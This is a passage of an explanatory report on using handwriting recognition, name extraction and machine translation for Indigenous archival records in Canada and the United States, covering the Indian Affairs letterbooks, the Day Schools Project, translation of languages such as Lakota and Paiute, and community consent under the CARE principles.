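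Recall is the share of the names in a text that a program finds, and precision is the share of its finds that really are names. Nobody seems to have published either figure for the Indian Affairs files or any other large set of North American government records about Indigenous people. Some of the closest work concerns the archive of the Dutch East India Company, whose old name indexes left out many people from marginalised groups. Mrinalini Luthra and her colleagues released nearly 70,000 annotations of that archive for others to use in training and testing programs. An archive that wanted to know how well a program handles Cree or Anishinaabe names would need similar annotations, though a few hundred marked pages would probably be enough for a first test.

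Programs are likely to have trouble with names like "Yellow Quill". A program trained on newspapers has learned to recognise names such as John Smith, and may read this one as a colour and a feather. If it does recognise the name, it must still determine whether the name refers to a chief, the band named after him or the band's reserve. Reconciliation, or matching the name to the right person or place, is harder still, because two different chiefs called Yellow Quill signed treaties with Canada in the 1870s, one Treaty 1 and the other Treaty 4. A program that merged them would mix up the histories of two nations.

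### The Indian Affairs letterbooks

The largest attempt to make Canada's Indian Affairs files (RG10) searchable began in March 2023. Library and Archives Canada, the national archives, holds the files. Anyone can view the microfilmed part of them on Héritage, a website run by the Canadian Research Knowledge Network (CRKN), a consortium made up mostly of universities. Héritage has 41 million pages, and CRKN estimates that 60% of them are handwritten.

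Earlier efforts had been small. The universities of British Columbia and Saskatchewan set out to digitize and describe a volume of the department's letters from 1871 to 1880, but the work never got past the pilot stage, according to UBC Library's *RG 10*. In 2020 CRKN started a project in which staff at twelve institutions transcribed documents by hand, but this method could never have covered some 25 million pages.

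CRKN then sent a sample to Transkribus. *Searchable Handwriting*, a talk on the project by Friedman, the manager of CRKN's heritage services, gives error rates of 1–2% for typewritten pages and 5–7% for handwriting. These are presumably character error rates (CERs). They come from a first test, and CRKN expected training to lower them. CRKN and the national archives planned to process two million images, about 8% of the handwritten pages on Héritage.

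The partners chose Indian Affairs partly because so many people use the files, especially researchers who prepare claims for First Nations. In its launch announcement, CRKN thanked the National Claims Research Directors, who run such research, and the Quebec historian Maxime Gohier for their help. The partners had also "engaged with" the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation and the Union of B.C. Indian Chiefs, and hoped to talk to other groups. These were sensible groups to consult, but they are mostly organizations that need the records opened, and the announcement mentions no discussion with individual nations about whether to transcribe letters about them.

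The first batch was the Departmental Letterbooks, which hold the department's outgoing letters. CRKN announced in October 2024 that all of this batch, about 600,000 pages, had been transcribed (*Departmental Letterbooks Fully Transcribed Through Intelligent Character Recognition (ICR) Pilot*). Anyone can now search the full text and download searchable copies.

Friedman explains that the letterbooks went first because their handwriting and format are fairly consistent, the letters deal with many subjects, and the existing descriptions were poor. He also describes their period, 1871 to 1929, as carrying a "low risk of sensitive content". That is reasonable for the privacy of living people, since a child of seven in 1929 would now be 104. It is much less convincing for a nation's collective interests, because the letters very probably discuss ceremonies. From 1885 Canadian law banned the potlatch,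 a ceremony of the Northwest Coast peoples, and later amendments banned other ceremonies. The department enforced these bans.

At the launch, CRKN and the national archives promised to assess the transcribed content for sensitive material and handle access accordingly. Neither seems to have published the result. The October 2024 announcement does not mention the assessment, and according to Friedman, more than 300,000 transcribed images were already online while the first batch was still in progress. The partners may have done the assessment without publishing it, but the people whose ancestors appear in the letters cannot check. Library and Archives Canada's *AI is here and LAC is ready*, which does not mention Indigenous peoples, commits the institution to evaluating its AI projects, communicating the outcomes, and keeping human judgment central to decisions about access. Publishing the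 assessment would be an easy way to honour that commitment.

The project has helped at least one of its intended users. Mark Werner of First Peoples Law, a firm that acts for First Nations, told CRKN that he was getting more hits from the letterbooks, including "a couple new finds that were super helpful" for specific claims. A specific claim is a First Nation's complaint that Canada broke a treaty or mismanaged the nation's land or money, and a single letter can matter a great deal to such a claim. Werner's comment is the only published account of this kind, and CRKN chose to publish it, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

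It is hard to find out how many pages the project has processed. Friedman listed 400,000 images already with Transkribus, another 500,000 on their way and a million that the partners had yet to choose. In late 2025, NWS Genealogy's *Canadian Government AI Initiatives and New Tools for Genealogical Research* (2025) summarized the federal government's new register of AI systems and put the number of transcribed Indian Affairs pages at over six million. That would be three times the planned total and ten times the last official count of 600,000. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) confirms that the register exists and lists over 400 systems, but gives no page count for any of them. The six million figure may come from confusion with the Day Schools Project, in which the national archives scanned nearly that many pages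 without publishing transcripts. The official count is safer to use until CRKN or the national archives publishes a new one.

The confusion is a small example of a larger weakness in the register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it and argues that such registers are not neutral records of what a government does, and that what officials choose to include limits what the public can hold them to account for. For the letterbooks, a community would want to know which reels the software has read and what the sensitivity assessment found. CRKN at least keeps a regularly updated spreadsheet of the finished reels.

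### When a search finds nothing

Friedman's talk includes one raw transcript, of a letter in which an official explains that the department has no money to increase a retired teacher's pension. The software turned "influence" into "in flicence" and ran the recipient's name, apparently written at the foot of the page, into an unfinished sentence. It gave the name as "A. F. Davin". The recipient was probably N. F. Davin, the member of parliament whose 1879 report recommended the industrial schools from which Canada's residential school system grew. Someone reading the letter might work this out, but a search for the exact phrase "N. F. Davin" would not find the letter.

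The error rate gives an estimate of how often an exact search will miss a name. If the software gets 5% of characters wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance that every letter of an eight-letter name is right is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 66%. At an error rate of 7%, it is 56%. An exact search would therefore miss about 34% to 44% of the mentions of the name.

| Character error rate | Eight-letter name intact | First four letters intact | At least one of three mentions intact |
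|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 7% | 56% | 75% | 91% |

Frogner told the senators that AI now transcribes handwriting with about 98% accuracy, which matches the 2% row. At that rate, about fifteen names on a school list of 100 eight-letter names would contain a mistake.

Real mistakes are not independent. They cluster on faded or badly filmed pages, so names survive more often on clean pages than the table shows, and less often on bad ones. If a clerk wrote a name three times in the same cramped hand, the software may well misread it the same way each time, so the last column is too optimistic. The software also uses context, which helps it much more with "department" than with a surname it has never seen.

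A match is good evidence because the user can check it against the page image, but a search that finds nothing proves very little. It would be a serious mistake for a claims researcher to conclude from an empty search that the department never wrote about a band, or for a family to conclude that the records never mention a child.

CRKN advises people searching for a name to use wildcards, symbols that stand for any letters. At a 5% error rate, searching for the first four letters and a wildcard raises the chance of a hit from 66% to 81%. It also returns more irrelevant results, since "King*" matches "king" and "kingdom" as well. A search for 1902 can bring up pages that merely contain a 1, a 9, a 0 and a 2, unless the user puts the year in quotation marks.

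The choice of recognition software also affects what a search can find. In 2026, CRKN's *Assessing AI-Powered OCR Tools* compared two programs on the *Chinese Times*, a Canadian newspaper. Paddle tended to drop words it could not read clearly, which made its text more pleasant to read. ABBYY detected more words, but its text was harder to read and sometimes contained garbled characters. The messier text can be more useful for search, because a wildcard may still find a name with two wrong letters but not one that the program left out. CRKN is planning its own open-source system for Héritage, with different recognition models for different kinds of document. It would be worth testing how the models handle unclear names before choosing them.

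### Letting readers correct the machine in New Mexico

The Indigenous Digital Archive, based in Santa Fe, put about 500,000 images of records online, many of them from the federal government's dealings with Native people, including its boarding schools. Software automatically tagged the names, places and subjects in the scans. Community members could then correct the tags, add what they knew, and propose that the archive black out or hide a passage.

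Letting readers correct names works well for this material. A man from a pueblo (a Native village community of the Southwest) may recognise his great-grandmother under three different spellings, which no program could do from the letters alone. His correction then helps everyone who later searches for her. But this process is slow, and the most famous names will probably get the most attention.

Redaction on request gives people a way to object that neither a reading room nor an ordinary website offers. But the page is already online when somebody notices the problem, and that person has to read the painful or private passage to ask for its removal. By then, a search engine or another reader may have copied it. The system also depends on the affected family knowing that the archive exists.

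In 2025 the archive passed to the National Native American Boarding School Healing Coalition (NABS), which works with survivors of the United States' Indian boarding schools and their descendants. The coalition had opened its own digital archive to the public in 2023. The transfer gave the records to an organization that is accountable to the people in them. But in April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled grants to the coalition worth more than $282,000, and work on digitizing over 100,000 pages stopped.

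The Canadian centre's funding is also uncertain. Frogner told the Senate committee that its core funding was not confirmed beyond March 2027. The team investigating each school and listing the children who attended had shrunk from five people to two, because the centre could offer only eighteen-month contracts and could not renew three of them. The centre had thoroughly documented about 25 of 144 schools. Even when an Indigenous institution holds the records, therefore, its funders still partly control them.

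### Descriptions written by people

Library and Archives Canada has also run a large project, the Day Schools Project, without publishing any machine transcripts. An estimated 200,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children attended the Federal Indian Day Schools, which operated from the late 1800s to the 1990s. Most of the children went home at the end of the day, and many were abused at the schools. Greenhorn and Boucher, who ran the project, report in *Improving Discoverability of Day Schools Records* (2026) that it scanned 5.7 million pages between 2022 and February 2026.

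Before the project, most of the records had only a brief description covering a whole batch of files. CRKN's *Digitizing 6 Million Day School Records* explains that staff wrote new descriptions for tens of thousands of individual files. Each description lists the kinds of document in the file, the communities and schools concerned, and any photographs or maps. It also records whether the file names students, but does not give their names.

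Leaving names out of the descriptions is a clever choice because a survivor can learn that a file from her school is worth requesting without the public learning who is in it. Most of the files remain closed under privacy law, and she has to make a formal request to see one, but she can now ask for a particular file instead of everything about the school. The drawback is that she cannot search for her own name or her brother's. If only another school's file mentions him, perhaps because he had moved, the descriptions may never lead her to it.

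The staff also made lists of synonyms, so that a search for one name finds the others. They started with 965 Indigenous place names and added 2,480 variants. For the day schools, they started with 174 names and added 1,144. A search for Kugluktuk, in Nunavut, can then find files in which officials called the place Coppermine. These lists would be just as useful for machine transcripts. Better handwriting recognition cannot solve this problem, because even a correct transcript of "Coppermine" would not match a search for Kugluktuk.

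The project leaves a large gap in protection. Library and Archives Canada's *Day Schools Project* notes that it left out the same department's microfilmed files, which are already on Héritage. A 1940s school file may therefore be closed to the public if it stayed on paper but open to everyone if it was filmed in the 1970s, regardless of what it contains about the children. If CRKN extends its transcription from the letterbooks to the filmed school files, the least protected records will become the easiest to search.

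The public may easily misunderstand "accessible" here. The Eastern Door, the newspaper of the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, told readers in *Millions of records made accessible* that they would now have access to almost six million records. More precisely, they can now search descriptions of the files and ask to see most of them.

### What becomes easier for everyone else

For decades, people named in the open Indian Affairs files were protected mainly by how hard it was to find anything about them. Anyone could legally read a letter about a woman's illness, but a stranger would have had to know which of thousands of reels to look at. Once the transcript is online, a neighbour, employer or journalist who searches for her surname may find the letter in a few seconds, even though the law has not changed.

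Records can still expose a family's private history after the person named in them has died. In a small community, a surname may be enough to identify a family, and old letters may reveal who a child's biological father was or why officials took the children away. Descendants may learn these things from a search result, or from someone else who found it first. Any former pupils who are still alive are exposed more directly.

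Extraction goes further than search because it can combine details that are harmless separately into an account of a person's life. The University of Ottawa leads a project, Digital Collections of the Future, that will apply AI to the 69 million images CRKN has online. The project's leader, Constance Crompton, gives an example in the university's *Unlocking our hidden stories* of a photograph whose description names a rich landowner but mentions only "his wife" or "a guide". Linking records might show who the guide was. Many guides in Canada were Indigenous, and their descendants might be delighted to learn the name. But the program could not tell which connections a family had reasons to keep private.

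A program can also link records wrongly. Schools gave many children common English or French names, so it can easily merge two girls called Mary in the same register into one person. It can also split one girl into two when a clerk spelled her name two ways. Merging is the worse error because it creates false information, and a family given the wrong place of burial may stop searching, whereas a family may eventually recover information hidden by a split. For this use, an archive should set its program to keep doubtful matches separate and let a person decide.

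Extraction also turns the department's vocabulary into data. Officials sorted people by band, agency and status, and used names for peoples and places that those peoples did not choose. When a program copies these labels into a column headed "group", they look like facts, and people may use them to draw maps. Greenhorn and Boucher acknowledge that the colonial classification persists in their own catalogue. To improve access without rewriting the records, they kept the officials' words and added other ways to find the records. The same compromise is probably right for a table of names, provided that a community's own name for itself comes first and the clerk's version appears as a variant.

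Library and Archives Canada warns that these records, which often use biased and hurtful language, can cause distress. Somebody who asks an archivist for a file has time to prepare and perhaps a person to talk to, but somebody who searches for a grandmother's name out of curiosity might immediately find an official's contemptuous letter about her.

The same questions are now coming up outside government archives. A system called IKTRACE locates Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. A community could use a tool like this to find out what scholars have published about it, sometimes without its knowledge, but a company looking for medicinal plants would also be interested in the results.

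### What survivors ask for

Survivors keep asking for these files, so none of this justifies leaving them unsearchable. Michael DeGagné, co-chair of Canada's National Council for Reconciliation, has been consulting former patients of the segregated Indian hospitals on what a legal settlement should provide. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Indigenous Peoples that he was shocked by how often they brought up records. They wanted their own and their families' files, and wanted them soon.

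Families looking for children who never came home have the strongest case for extraction. The government never kept comprehensive records of the residential schools, and officials did not record many of the deaths. Children also moved between schools, hospitals, tuberculosis clinics and orphanages, and Frogner told the senators that the school records alone are not enough to trace them. A program that could match a name across all these institutions might find in an afternoon a connection that a researcher would take years to find, or never find. Frogner's centre has applied for money to transcribe its millions of handwritten records with AI. Communities complain to him that many are in nineteenth-century missionary French, sometimes with Latin, so even people who can read the handwriting may need help understanding them.

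But Frogner also said that he works every day with survivors who do not want their own relatives to see their records. A survivor can want to find out what happened to her sister and also want to keep her own file from her children, so neither opening nor closing the whole collection would satisfy her.

At the same hearing, DeGagné and Frogner disagreed about whether to destroy the records of the Independent Assessment Process, which decided compensation for abuse in the residential schools. About 35,000 survivors testified to it in private. The government is due to destroy the records in September 2027, except where a survivor has chosen to preserve them. DeGagné thinks the promise of privacy must stand, because people would never have spoken without it. Frogner thinks destroying the records would be obscene, and that archives can keep files closed for generations, as they do with health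 and legal records.

Frogner and DeGagné are each partly right. Frogner's centre could keep the files safe, and it leaves the final decision about each testimony to the survivor. But as DeGagné argues, an institution cannot fairly change the terms on which survivors gave their testimony. He regrets that nobody asked them at the time whether their families could agree to a release after twenty years. An archive that is about to transcribe new interviews or private papers can still ask this question, and it can ask separately about search and name extraction.

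A restriction on a file has to cover its transcript, the index and any table of names made from it, as well as the page images. If a website lets anyone search a closed collection and replies only that one file matches, a user who types in a neighbour's name still learns that the neighbour is in it. If the file comes from a hospital or an abuse inquiry, this may be all the user wanted to know. An archive can still run the software on closed files and let trained staff search the results for survivors and families, who would then get most of the benefit.

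*Introduction to CRKN* (Appavoo, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) lists the features planned for CRKN's new platform. The platform would recognise all the handwriting, tag every named person and place, link them in a graph and let users ask questions about the collection in conversation. It would also allow controlled access to sensitive or community-owned content, and Traditional Knowledge Labels where appropriate. The order in which CRKN builds these features matters. If the access controls come last, the names will already be in the graph, and probably in copies elsewhere, before communities can decide which files the software should link.

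## Machine translation of Indigenous-language texts

Many descendants of people who wrote in Lakota or Kwak'wala speak only English, so they cannot read the pages that an archive search finds. Software that translated these pages into rough English would let them read what their ancestors wrote. Translation software works very well between English and French, but much worse for most Indigenous languages. Its mistakes are hard to notice because the English is usually fluent.

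### How a language model translates

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a word, and then writes the translation one token at a time. It learns which words match across languages mainly from parallel text, where the same passage appears in both languages. French and English have many millions of sentence pairs. For Lakota, *LakotaBERT* (2025) describes a collection of 105,000 sentences, including some in English, from books, websites and other sources.

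Developers can make up for some of this shortage by putting dictionary entries, translated examples or a short grammar into the prompt. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) found that this helped most when the prompt explained morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, and when the model was weak to begin with.

Another option is to train a program that only translates. *BYOL* (2026) compared such programs with OpenAI's GPT-4o on Inuktitut, which has more parallel text than most Indigenous languages because Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English. On the automatic metric that gave the higher scores of the two used, GPT-4o averaged 30 out of 100 translating into English and 13 into Inuktitut. Giving it five example translations raised these scores to 33 and 18, still far below those of the dedicated programs. GPT-4o dates from 2024,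 so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

*Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero et al., 2026) tests how much models understand of 13 Latin American languages. Each model gets a Spanish sentence with a word missing, such as "It has 20 ___ a day", and must choose between calories, books, volunteers and dollars, which the Spanish alone does not settle. The model then also gets the full sentence in an Indigenous language. In this example the language is Guarani, and the sentence mentions people who work, which points to "volunteers". If the model does better with the added sentence, it must understand some of the Guarani. A separate test asks models to name the language of a sentence.

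The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the most consistent use of the Indigenous sentences.

| Language | Sentences whose language it named correctly | Percentage points gained from the Indigenous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 100% | 45 |
| Guarani | 100% | 42 |
| Nahuatl | 99% | 39 |
| Aymara | 100% | 31 |
| Wayuunaiki | 97% | 9 |
| Otomí | 1% | 10 |
| Bribri | 0% | 4 |
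| Chatino | 0% | 3 |
| Rarámuri | 7% | −1 |

The last three results in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from chance. The five languages at the top all have their own Wikipedia editions, though the Wayuunaiki one had only 695 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Wayuunaiki correctly 92% of the time but gained nothing from reading it, which shows that a model can recognise a language while understanding little of it. Newer models probably do better on Quechua and Guarani, but this is less clear for languages with almost no text online.

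### Long words, several spellings and old vocabulary

Many Indigenous languages express in one word what English spreads over several. *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Rosales and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Owens Valley Paiute, a language of eastern California with only a few fluent speakers. "The cook saw the walkers" is *sawa-dü-ii hukaw̃ia-doka ui-buni-ku*. The words for "cook" and "walkers" are both nouns formed from verbs. The last word is the verb, with a prefix that refers to the walkers and a suffix that marks the tense. A model that mistranslates the prefix may get the verb right but be wrong about whom the cook saw.

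Paiute also has distinctions that English lacks, including one word for "you and I" and other forms of "we" that include or exclude the listener. If a leader told a visiting official that "we" would keep using a piece of land, whether "we" included the official could matter a great deal. A human translator could explain this in a note, but a program that returns one English sentence probably would not.

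Long words are harder still to translate because models split text into tokens, which developers choose to suit the languages common in the training text. An English word may be a single token, while a Paiute word breaks into many fragments that mean little on their own. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured what share of a model's tokens a language uses. In one model, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of 151,669 tokens, or 1.6%. Across 22 language pairs and 15 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 and NLLB, translations were generally worse for languages that used a smaller share. The correlation between token share and translation quality was between 0.47 and 0.72 for all but one of the models.

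The study included no Indigenous American language, and the measure may not suit Lakota. Lakota is written in the Latin alphabet, so a Lakota text could contain many tokens that the model learned from English, even if the model never learned what they mean in Lakota.

Spelling adds to the problem, since a model that has learned a word in one Lakota orthography may not recognise it in another. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) describes training mBART, a multilingual translation model, on Aymara, Guarani and Quechua. Artificial training sentences improved the scores for all three, but Quechua gained mainly from a simple program that made the spelling consistent. An archive could similarly convert a copy of each transcript of Ella Deloria's Lakota stories into a modern spelling before translating it.

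Archival texts also use words that rarely appear online, such as names for ceremonies, medicines and relatives. For comparison, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on the Ancient Greek of the physician Galen. On a work that already had modern translations, the models' average quality score was 95.2, with 5 critical errors in 30 translations. On previously untranslated text, the average was 79.9, with 57 critical errors in 30 translations. The models may have learned from the published translations, or the untranslated text may be harder, but in either case an archive's unpublished notebooks are more like the untranslated text.

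Some translation errors sound reasonable. Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues (2025), in *Alligators All Around*, found that translation programs for small languages tend to confuse words of the same kind, so that a lion becomes an alligator or orange becomes purple. They found the problem in data covering 122 languages and reduced it by having a language model correct the output with a full word list in its prompt. An alligator in a story about a lion might make a reader suspicious, but an English reader would have no reason to doubt a translation that replaced one medicinal plant with another, or an aunt with a grandmother.

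### Mistakes carried over from the transcript

A translation program works from the transcript, so it starts with all the transcript's mistakes. In the Lakota study by Wright and colleagues, the untrained software made errors in half of the words. Their trained model, with automatic line finding, had a character error rate of 7%. At that rate, up to about three in ten five-letter words would contain a mistake.

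Missing diacritics, the most common error, can change a word's meaning. In modern Lakota spelling, *ží* means tawny and *zí* means yellow. If the transcript drops the mark from *ží*, a fluent reader would probably notice, but a reader who has only the English translation, "yellow", cannot tell that anything went wrong. Names that the recognition software has invented would also appear in the translation.

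Correcting the transcript before translating it is worth the extra time, and it also helps models later trained on that text. LakotaBERT's developers trained it partly on text from recognition software, and they list the errors in that text among its limitations.

### Frontier models on Lakota

Lance Robertson tested the strongest available models in *Evaluating frontier LLM translation capability for Lakota*, a paper for the July 2026 AmericasNLP workshop on Indigenous languages. According to Wright and colleagues, he found that even these models cannot translate Lakota reliably. His results presumably do not cover models released after 15 April 2026, the deadline in AmericasNLP's call for papers, *6th Workshop on NLP for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*. Some of the translations may be good, but archive users who don't read Lakota cannot tell which ones.

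Better scores for other small languages do not necessarily mean that models have learned to translate them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Translation or Recitation?*, examined why published results for very small languages vary so much. Much of the variation came from overlap between the training and test sentences and from how much of the language was in the model's general training data, rather than from the models' ability. If a test sentence closely resembles one from training, the model can score well by repeating the memorized translation. Chen and colleagues propose publishing measures of these effects with each score, as well as how varied the text is and how many tokens its words break into.

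For many small languages, the Bible is one of the few long texts available. But a verse has much the same English version whichever language it comes from, so a program trained on Bibles in several languages can learn to recite the English instead of translating. In *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages* (2024), Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues trained programs on Bibles in 39 Brazilian Indigenous languages and rephrased the training sentences to counter this memorization.

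A test on Deloria's Lakota stories could be misleading because she published many of them with English translations, and a model that produced good English might be reproducing her translation from its training data. A fairer test would use unpublished pages, but sending them to a company's model could break the community's rules on who may read them. The community could run the test on its own computers, though probably only with smaller models.

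This kind of memorisation makes a model look better than it is, so it cannot explain the models' poor results in Robertson's test. If that test included published text, the models might do even worse on an unpublished notebook.

### Scoring translations that few people can read

Most studies score translations automatically, by comparing them with a human translation called the reference. One common score, chrF, counts short runs of characters that appear in both:

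chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P is the share of character runs in the program's translation that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of runs in the reference that also appear in the program's translation. β is usually 2, which gives R more weight. The full score averages over runs of one to six characters.

The table gives scores for two possible translations of an example sentence whose reference translation is "He did not sign the treaty". The scores count only runs of three letters and ignore spaces.

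| Translation | P | R | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did sign the treaty | 14 of 16 | 14 of 19 | 76 |
| He refused to sign it | 2 of 15 | 2 of 19 | 11 |

The first translation reverses the meaning but scores high, while the second is nearly right but scores low. Such cases may partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but tests for Indigenous languages are often small. Researchers still have good reason to prefer chrF to BLEU, an older score that compares whole words. In a language with long words, BLEU gives no credit for a word with a wrong ending, whereas chrF gives credit for the correct part.

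*Mitrasamgraha* (2026) compared chrF and BLEU scores with two experts' ratings of 100 Sanskrit sentences machine-translated into English. Neither score matched the experts' ratings well. Scores from neural networks, including a method that uses a language model to rate translations, came much closer.

Language models are less promising as judges of Lakota translations. A model that cannot translate Lakota reliably is unlikely to judge a translation correctly unless it has a human translation to compare it with. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) lists other weaknesses of such judges, including a bias toward their own output.

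Fluent speakers are the best judges of machine translation, but there are few of them, and marking its output takes time they could spend teaching.

### Adding the rules of grammar

Coleman and colleagues tried to avoid mistranslation by having the language model handle as little of the Paiute as possible. In their main system, Pipeline, the model breaks an English sentence into simpler ones and fills in a form for each, recording who acts, what they do, when, and to whom. Ordinary code then builds the Paiute sentence from the form, following Paiute grammar. The system translates the result back into English so the user can compare it with the original.

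Coleman's team tested five methods on 150 English sentences, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Besides Pipeline, they had the model build sentences by choosing one Paiute word at a time, gave it a short grammar, gave it a dictionary to search, and fine-tuned it on 393 sentence pairs. Pipeline did best overall, and the dictionary and fine-tuning consistently did worse than the other methods. Fine-tuning might do better with more sentence pairs, but for a language like Paiute somebody would have to write them. The team generated its 393 pairs with its own grammar code.

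The pipeline never produces an ungrammatical sentence. When it lacks a word, it keeps the English one, so "The king wore a crown" becomes *[crown]-neika [king]-uu ma-[wear]-ku*. A learner can see which words are missing and still learn the sentence structure, whereas a guessed translation could teach them a false word.

There were too few fluent speakers to judge all the output, so intermediate speakers checked the grammar, and the team then scored how close in meaning each Paiute sentence, translated back into English, was to the original. As a baseline, they compared all 11,175 possible pairs of unrelated sentences in their test set. The average similarity was 0.569, so they treated scores above 0.746, three standard deviations higher, as very unlikely to come from unrelated sentences.

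This is a sensible idea for a language with no reference translations, but the threshold is easy to pass. The Pipeline system turned "My brother and I went hiking" into "My brother went. I went." This lost the hiking and the sense that the two went together, and the team itself calls it a poor result, but it still scored 0.837. The scoring also somewhat favours systems built on grammar rules, because an ungrammatical sentence gets zero and these systems cannot produce one.

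The bigger limitation for an archive is that Pipeline translates from English into Paiute. It can help people make lessons or simple signs. To translate an old letter, a program would have to work from Paiute into English and handle whatever words and constructions the writer used. The code can translate its own sentences back into English because it already has the structure it built them from.

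### False text in circulation

Bad translations have already reached Indigenous communities. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) describes two cases. The paper is by Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council, the Endangered Languages Project, and the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a British Columbia government agency that supports First Nations languages.

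After Typhoon Merbok struck western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency sent Alaska Natives information in their own languages on how to apply for disaster relief. The Alaska broadcaster KYUK reported in January 2023 that the text was unintelligible. Pine and the two organisations say only that the papers were "believed to be AI-translated", though people often cite the case as an example of machine translation gone wrong. The agency sent the papers before language models were widely used for translation. An incompetent human translator, or someone copying words from an unrelated book, could also have produced nonsense.

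The agency failed to have a speaker of the language read the papers before sending them out. That check would have caught the problem whatever its cause. People who had just been through a storm received instructions they could not use.

In the second case, Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree language book only after APTN News, the news service of Canada's Indigenous television network, contacted the company. Pine and the two organisations say that AI-generated vocabulary books for Indigenous languages, full of false information and credited to authors who do not exist, have been sold through Amazon and similar sites. Most buyers of a beginner's book cannot tell that the words are wrong.

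False text does more damage to a small language than to a large one, partly because it makes up a larger share of the available text. Putting 10,000 false Lakota sentences online would account for about 9% of a collection the size of *LakotaBERT*'s, while the same number of false English sentences would make no measurable difference to the English on the web. The next Lakota model might learn from the false sentences and produce more of them.

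There are also fewer people to correct the mistakes. An English learner with a bad phrasebook will soon talk to someone who corrects her, but a Cree or Paiute learner may rarely meet a fluent speaker and may teach the wrong word to her children. Coleman and colleagues give the risk that mistakes will spread through teaching materials as a reason to value correct grammar over wide coverage.

If an archive publishes machine translations without labelling them, a later researcher may cite one as a historical source, or a teacher may use one in a lesson. The archive should at least label every machine translation as such, give the program and date, and keep the original text beside it.

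### Who would use the translations

The best argument for machine translation is that human translators will probably never get through most of these pages. If Lakota elders had to translate every page from scratch, many descendants would die without reading what their families wrote. With rough machine drafts, an elder could correct a page, or skim several and choose which one to translate carefully. A descendant who will never learn the language could find out that a letter is about her great-grandfather, and then ask a speaker to translate it properly.

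The case for machine translation is strongest for records in French or Spanish, which models translate well. Many residential school records contain French written by missionaries, and English drafts of these could help families now, though someone should still check the names and any unusual terms.

Machine-translated drafts from an Indigenous language are less certain to help. Correcting a poor draft may take longer than translating from scratch. A fluent but wrong draft can also mislead the person correcting it, who may adjust the wording without noticing that the original is about something else. A project could test whether drafts help by timing a few elders as they translate ten pages with drafts and ten without, then asking another speaker to compare the translations.

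People who teach Lakota also object to machine translation because students need the practice, which is one reason Wright and colleagues did not automate it. A student who works through a sentence has to find the verb, take off its prefixes and decide who is doing what. If a program does that for her, she gets the story in English but does not learn to read the next one in Lakota.

Deloria's pages suit this kind of teaching especially well. Her own translations accompany the stories, so a student can cover the English, try a passage and then check it. The students need an accurate transcript of the Lakota, and a machine translation would add very little.

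A student may be better off without a machine-translated draft, but a descendant looking for a relative's letter may badly need one. An archive could offer drafts on request and leave them out of its teaching collection. Some texts should not be translated for outsiders at all, however good the software becomes.

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas, including Aymara, Maya, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec. Most had a positive view of machine translation for their languages, but they wanted researchers to work closely with the community. They also cared about translation quality and wanted open access to the results.

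Of the 22 respondents, 17 said that their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. One wrote that "no one has the right to restrict the spread of the language". These answers count against the assumption that Indigenous people generally want to keep their languages private. But the sample was small, and the researchers found respondents through social media, project websites and personal contacts, which probably favoured people who already liked the idea. Mager and colleagues warn that the answers do not represent whole communities, and that wariness varies greatly between parts of the world. The answers are therefore weak evidence about Lakota communities, where some members want even published stories kept from the general public.

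Some of the wariness comes from how outsiders have used translation. Missionaries translated the Bible into Indigenous languages to convert people, and governments used translation as a tool of control. Manuel Mager belongs to the community of Zoquipan in the Mexican state of Nayarit, where Christians' use of a Bible translated by the missionary organisation SIL set off an internal conflict. Missionary Bible translations are now used as training data, so a program that has learned a language mostly from them might describe a community's own ceremonies in Christian terms.

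Pine and the two organisations add that companies often demonstrate their tools in English, which makes them look better than they will be in an Indigenous language. They want qualified speakers to review a model before release, and they want companies to ask for consent before building one. Meta did not ask for consent before building speech models trained on scraped recordings. Mager and colleagues found that some communities restrict the sharing of their language, and concluded that researchers cannot take a community's agreement for granted.

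## The CARE principles and community consent

Before a project can ask for a community's agreement, somebody has to work out whom to ask and what the community would be agreeing to. Indigenous organisations have written several sets of principles that help with this. The broadest are the CARE principles, which apply to data about Indigenous peoples anywhere in the world.

### The four principles

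The CARE principles came out of the open data movement. Scholars drafted them on 8 November 2018 at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, during a meeting of the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato in New Zealand led the work with eleven others. The alliance, a network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups, published the principles in September 2019 after a year of public discussion.

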